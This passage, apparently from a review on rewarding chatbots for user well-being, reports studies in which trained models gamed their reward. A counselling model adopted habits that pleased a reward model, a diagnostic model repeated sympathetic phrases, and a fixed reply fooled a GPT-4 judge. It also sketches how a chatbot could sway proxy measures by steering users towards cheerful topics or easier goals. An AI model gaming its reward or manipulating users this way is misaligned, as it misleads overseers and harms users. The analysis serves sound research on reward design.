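Using psychologists' judgement did not prevent reward hacking in a similar experiment. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 30,000 pairs of counselling replies, with preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. They then trained a larger Qwen model to write replies that the reward model scored highly, and tested it on MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counselling from 1 to 6.

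The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The counselling model had picked up habits that the reward model favoured. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The model also asked several questions at once and credited patients with insights they hadn't expressed. By the end, more than 90% of its replies showed at least one of 20 such habits. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to object to a single "Okay". The habit becomes irritating only when it appears in most replies, which the psychologist can't see from one pair.

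Baldo and colleagues countered this with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 examined 32 recent replies and could add a description of one undesirable habit to a list. Another model checked every new reply against the list, and the reward became

reward = predicted preference − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the reply)

With these penalties, the MindEval score ended at 3.84. GLM 5.2 also rated the benchmark, which could have favoured its own penalties, but two other models rated the same conversations and found advantages at least as large. All the raters were still language models, and the patients were simulated. The method also works only on habits that appear in the text and that the model looking for them recognizes as bad.

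Correcting the reward model was less successful. The researchers added about 15,000 training pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the habits they had found. The reward model's agreement with held-out preferences rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. The counselling model trained against the new reward model developed mostly different bad habits, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell.

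Huang and colleagues saw no such decline, and the amount of training doesn't easily explain the difference, since their model wrote about 90,000 replies during training and Baldo and colleagues' wrote about 102,000. But the model in *TherapyGym* started near the bottom of its scale, so it had a lot of real skill to gain, whereas Baldo and colleagues' model had already received extra training for clinical work. The reward in *TherapyGym* also named specific skills, such as setting an agenda, which are easier to check than a general preference. Longer training might still have produced a decline.

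A reward for a specific skill can still fail if the skill is easy to imitate. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to question and diagnose patients. A model judge scored each reply from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy. Early in training, the language model sometimes repeated sympathetic statements that raised its empathy score but added little information.

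A five-point gain in empathy added only 0.08 to the reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.13 for the same gain in information gathering. But repeating a kind phrase is much easier than working out the most useful next question, so the model learned to do it early. Lai and colleagues call these cases minor. They read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day and adjusted the penalties and weights. They report that later checks showed the changes had worked, but they give no counts.

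The finished model had learned more than stock phrases. Its empathy score on a separate benchmark rose from 43 to 94 out of 100, and people without medical training preferred its empathy to that of four other models. They read the conversations as outsiders, so their preference doesn't show that a sick person would have felt better or recovered sooner.

### How far can a model judge replace a person?

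Training needs thousands of ratings, and clinicians are slow and expensive, so the outside rater is usually another language model. The obvious check is whether it agrees with people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a model judge to check 48,540 simulated conversations for behaviours that might help or harm users, such as encouraging them to reason for themselves. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667:

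kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases.

Model judges and people agree less when the question is a matter of degree. Contreras, who compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, also had both people and model judges rate that behaviour. Across 25 models, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. In *TherapyGym*, the best judge's rankings of conversations correlated at 0.56 with the clinicians', nearly as high as the 0.58 between clinicians. In *Doctor-R1*, the corresponding correlation between the judge and two physicians was only 0.24, based on 40 cases.

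Even a judge as good as a second clinician may be unsafe to train on, because agreement measured before training doesn't show what the judge's errors have in common. Suppose the judge is wrong in one case in six. If the errors are random, they average out over many conversations. But if they all concern one type of reply, which the judge always overrates and which makes up a sixth of replies at first, training will make that type more common. Once it makes up most of the replies, the judge will be wrong most of the time.

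Contreras found one such shared error. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with a reply's word count, while people's ratings correlated at only 0.44. People evidently distinguish a useful long reply from one full of padding. A model trained to seem concise to these judges could simply write less, even when the user needed a full explanation.

Adding a second automated measure may not reveal bias in models' self-reports. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with a user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the sample was small. If it holds, a company that used model judges to validate self-reports would have mistaken a bias shared by both for evidence that the self-reports were accurate.

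Deliberate attempts to fool judges have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues rewrote therapists' lines in 320 conversations with more than three times as many therapy jargon terms, but their judge's average score hardly changed (0.232 before and 0.228 after). Lengthening the replies made no difference either. By contrast, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that one fixed reply, unrelated to any of the questions, could win 86.5% of comparisons on a popular benchmark that used GPT-4 as the judge. They had designed the reply to confuse the judge, whereas a model in training would have to find such a trick by trial and error.

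Judges also differ in the kind of mistakes they make. The one in *TherapyGym* caught 86% of the safety failures that clinicians had marked, but 53% of its warnings were false alarms. That balance is sensible for choosing which conversations a person should review. If the warnings were used as penalties in training, they would punish many harmless replies, and the failures the judge missed could still become more common, much as borderline conversations did when Williams and colleagues filtered simulated feedback.

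### Counting what people do

All these raters judge conversations. A company that wants to know whether users' lives improved could instead look at what users do, but many "behavioural" results are still self-reports. In the trial that had people give up AI assistants, for example, the finding that they spent more time with other people came from their own answers.

Devices avoid this problem but are not perfectly accurate. Diane Lauderdale and colleagues compared reported and recorded sleep in 2008, using wrist monitors on 669 middle-aged adults in Chicago. People said they slept 6.8 hours on average, while the monitors recorded about 6, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.47. A chatbot can't raise a monitor's reading just by persuading people that they slept more, but these monitors infer sleep from stillness. A model rewarded for recorded sleep could advise people with insomnia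 to lie still in the dark for longer, which would raise the reading and might make the insomnia worse.

Researchers can also use phones and small recorders to estimate how much time people spend with others. In 2010, Matthias Mehl and colleagues had 79 students wear a device that recorded short samples of sound over four days. Students with higher well-being spent less time alone, with a correlation of −0.35. Time spent alone accounted for only about 12% of the differences in well-being, and the study couldn't show which caused the other. The recordings also capture friends who never agreed to take part, which makes the method hard to use with millions of users.

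Goals seem more promising because users choose them. If someone wants to quit smoking, a breath test can check whether they have smoked recently, and the result doesn't depend on how they feel about the chatbot. But most goals have no such test. A model rewarded when users meet their goals could also encourage them to set easier ones. A user who planned to apply for ten jobs might agree that three is more realistic, and then meet that goal. To prevent this, the company could record the goal before the user starts talking to the model, but users sometimes have good reasons to change their goals.

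Return visits are the easiest behaviour to record, because every company already has the data, but they are a poor target. Suppose a woman who can't sleep talks to a chatbot on 20 nights a month. If it helps her find a routine that works, she may need it on only five nights the next month. If it is just good company, she may come back on 25. A reward for visits would favour a chatbot that keeps her company over one that helps her sleep, even if the visits are recorded accurately.

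People can keep using a product that doesn't improve their well-being. In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The users' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, yet the typical user had asked for around $100 to stay away. Visits show what people choose in the moment, and that choice may come from a habit they would rather not have. In the four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions also left people wanting more of the chatbot's company but no better off.

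### Why laboratory tasks are often unreliable

Psychologists also measure behaviour with short computer tasks, which could show whether months of using a chatbot affect people's attention or self-control. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue, and the extra time is the score.

Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner had people do seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart, and reported in 2018 that reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most of the scores. Part of the reason is that many scores are differences between two reaction times. If the two times vary equally between people, each has reliability r, and they correlate at c, the reliability of the difference is

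(r − c) / (1 − c)

If each time has a reliability of r = 0.9 and the two times correlate at c = 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. People who are fast in one condition are usually fast in the other, so subtracting one time from the other removes most of the real differences between people and leaves the random errors.

Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox because the tasks became popular by producing the same effect in nearly everyone. People's scores therefore vary little, which makes it hard to distinguish between individuals reliably. A company could still use such a task to compare the averages of two groups, because random errors largely cancel out when the groups are large. But the task would be mostly noise as a reward for individual conversations.

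Scores on objective tests can also improve without the benefit they are supposed to indicate. In the review of cognitive training for ADHD, children's scores on laboratory tests of working memory rose by about half a standard deviation, but their schoolwork did not improve significantly. Cognitive training often uses tasks that resemble the tests, so the children may only have become better at those tasks. A chatbot that offered "brain exercises" could raise its users' scores in the same way.

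### Loneliness has no behavioural substitute

Some constructs consist of feelings rather than behaviour. Loneliness depends on how people feel about the company they have, so a recorder that counts conversations can't measure it. People may be lonely despite seeing their children every day, or content after a week alone. A count of social contacts would also have missed the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found among users of their sycophantic chatbot.

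Behaviour can still show whether an answer is plausible. If users of a new chatbot say they are much less lonely but see friends half as often, the company should find out why before releasing it. Behavioural records can't explain the change, so the company has to ask the users. A count of social contacts would be harder to sway than the loneliness scale, but it wouldn't measure loneliness.

### Reading well-being from users' words

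Chatbot companies could also use a language model to estimate users' well-being from their ordinary messages, without a questionnaire. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, people spoke or wrote about their satisfaction with life and their autonomy, and also filled in standard questionnaires. GPT-4's estimates from the text correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.75 for life satisfaction and 0.49 for autonomy.

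The first figure is high, but the participants had been asked about what the questionnaire measures, so their texts were close to self-reports. Estimates from less direct material are weaker. In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) used recordings in which 111 people in Scotland spoke for a minute or two about their days during the Covid lockdown. They gave the transcripts to 12 language models and compared the models' estimates with the participants' scores on a questionnaire covering six aspects of well-being. The highest statistically significant correlation was 0.44.

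Loweimi and colleagues also report correlations of up to 0.8 after leaving out the 20% of recordings whose estimates were furthest from the person's real score. Any method looks better after such a selection, and a company couldn't make it without already knowing the scores. The researchers reasonably point out that some recordings were very short, but choosing recordings by length would have tested that explanation more fairly. Most of the models also underestimated well-being, with average estimates between 54 and 86, compared with a real average of 92.

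This measure has a worse problem as a reward, because the chatbot influences what users write. In the study of life satisfaction, the answers clustered around positive emotions and social themes. A chatbot could therefore raise the estimate by asking "What was the nicest thing your family did this week?" instead of "How was your week?" Users would write about happier things without being any happier. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone mentioned a problem would raise the estimate even more, although people who mention problems may be the ones who most need to talk.

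The company could instead estimate well-being from texts that users write once a month for an outside organization, in answer to a fixed question. This would stop the model from choosing the topic, but the measure would again be a self-report, with most of the weaknesses of a questionnaire and some extra error from the language model that reads the texts.

The table compares the main options. The evidence from training is almost entirely about measures of the conversation, not of the user's life afterwards.

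| Measure | What it captures | How a model could sway it | Cost | Evidence under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's questionnaire | The user's own view, including inner states | Flattery, selected facts, lower standards | Low per form, but needs many users | Models learned to sway simulated users' ratings; no test with real users' later scores |
| Friend or relative | Visible changes over months | Indirectly, through what the user tells them | High; needs another person's consent | None |
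| Clinician who reads the conversation | The chatbot's skill and safety | Learning a style that experts like | Very high | Clinicians confirmed gains in Huang and colleagues' model; Baldo and colleagues' model exploited predicted expert preferences |
| Model judge | Whatever its instructions describe | Exploiting errors the judge makes consistently | About 3 cents per conversation in *TherapyGym* | Real gains in skill, but also repeated sympathy in Lai and colleagues' model |
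| Recorded sleep or social contact | Specific behaviour, not how it feels | Advice that raises the count without helping | Moderate; intrusive | None for chatbots |
| Goals met | Progress the user chose | Encouraging easier goals | Low if self-reported, higher if checked | None with verified goals |
| Return visits | Use of the product | Habit, attachment, unsolved problems | Almost nothing | Companies optimize for use, but seldom check its effect on well-being |
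| Laboratory task | A narrow skill such as attention | Practice on similar tasks | Moderate | None for chatbots; training raised children's test scores but not their schoolwork |
| Well-being inferred from messages | Mood and topics in the text | Steering users towards cheerful topics | Low, but intrusive | None |
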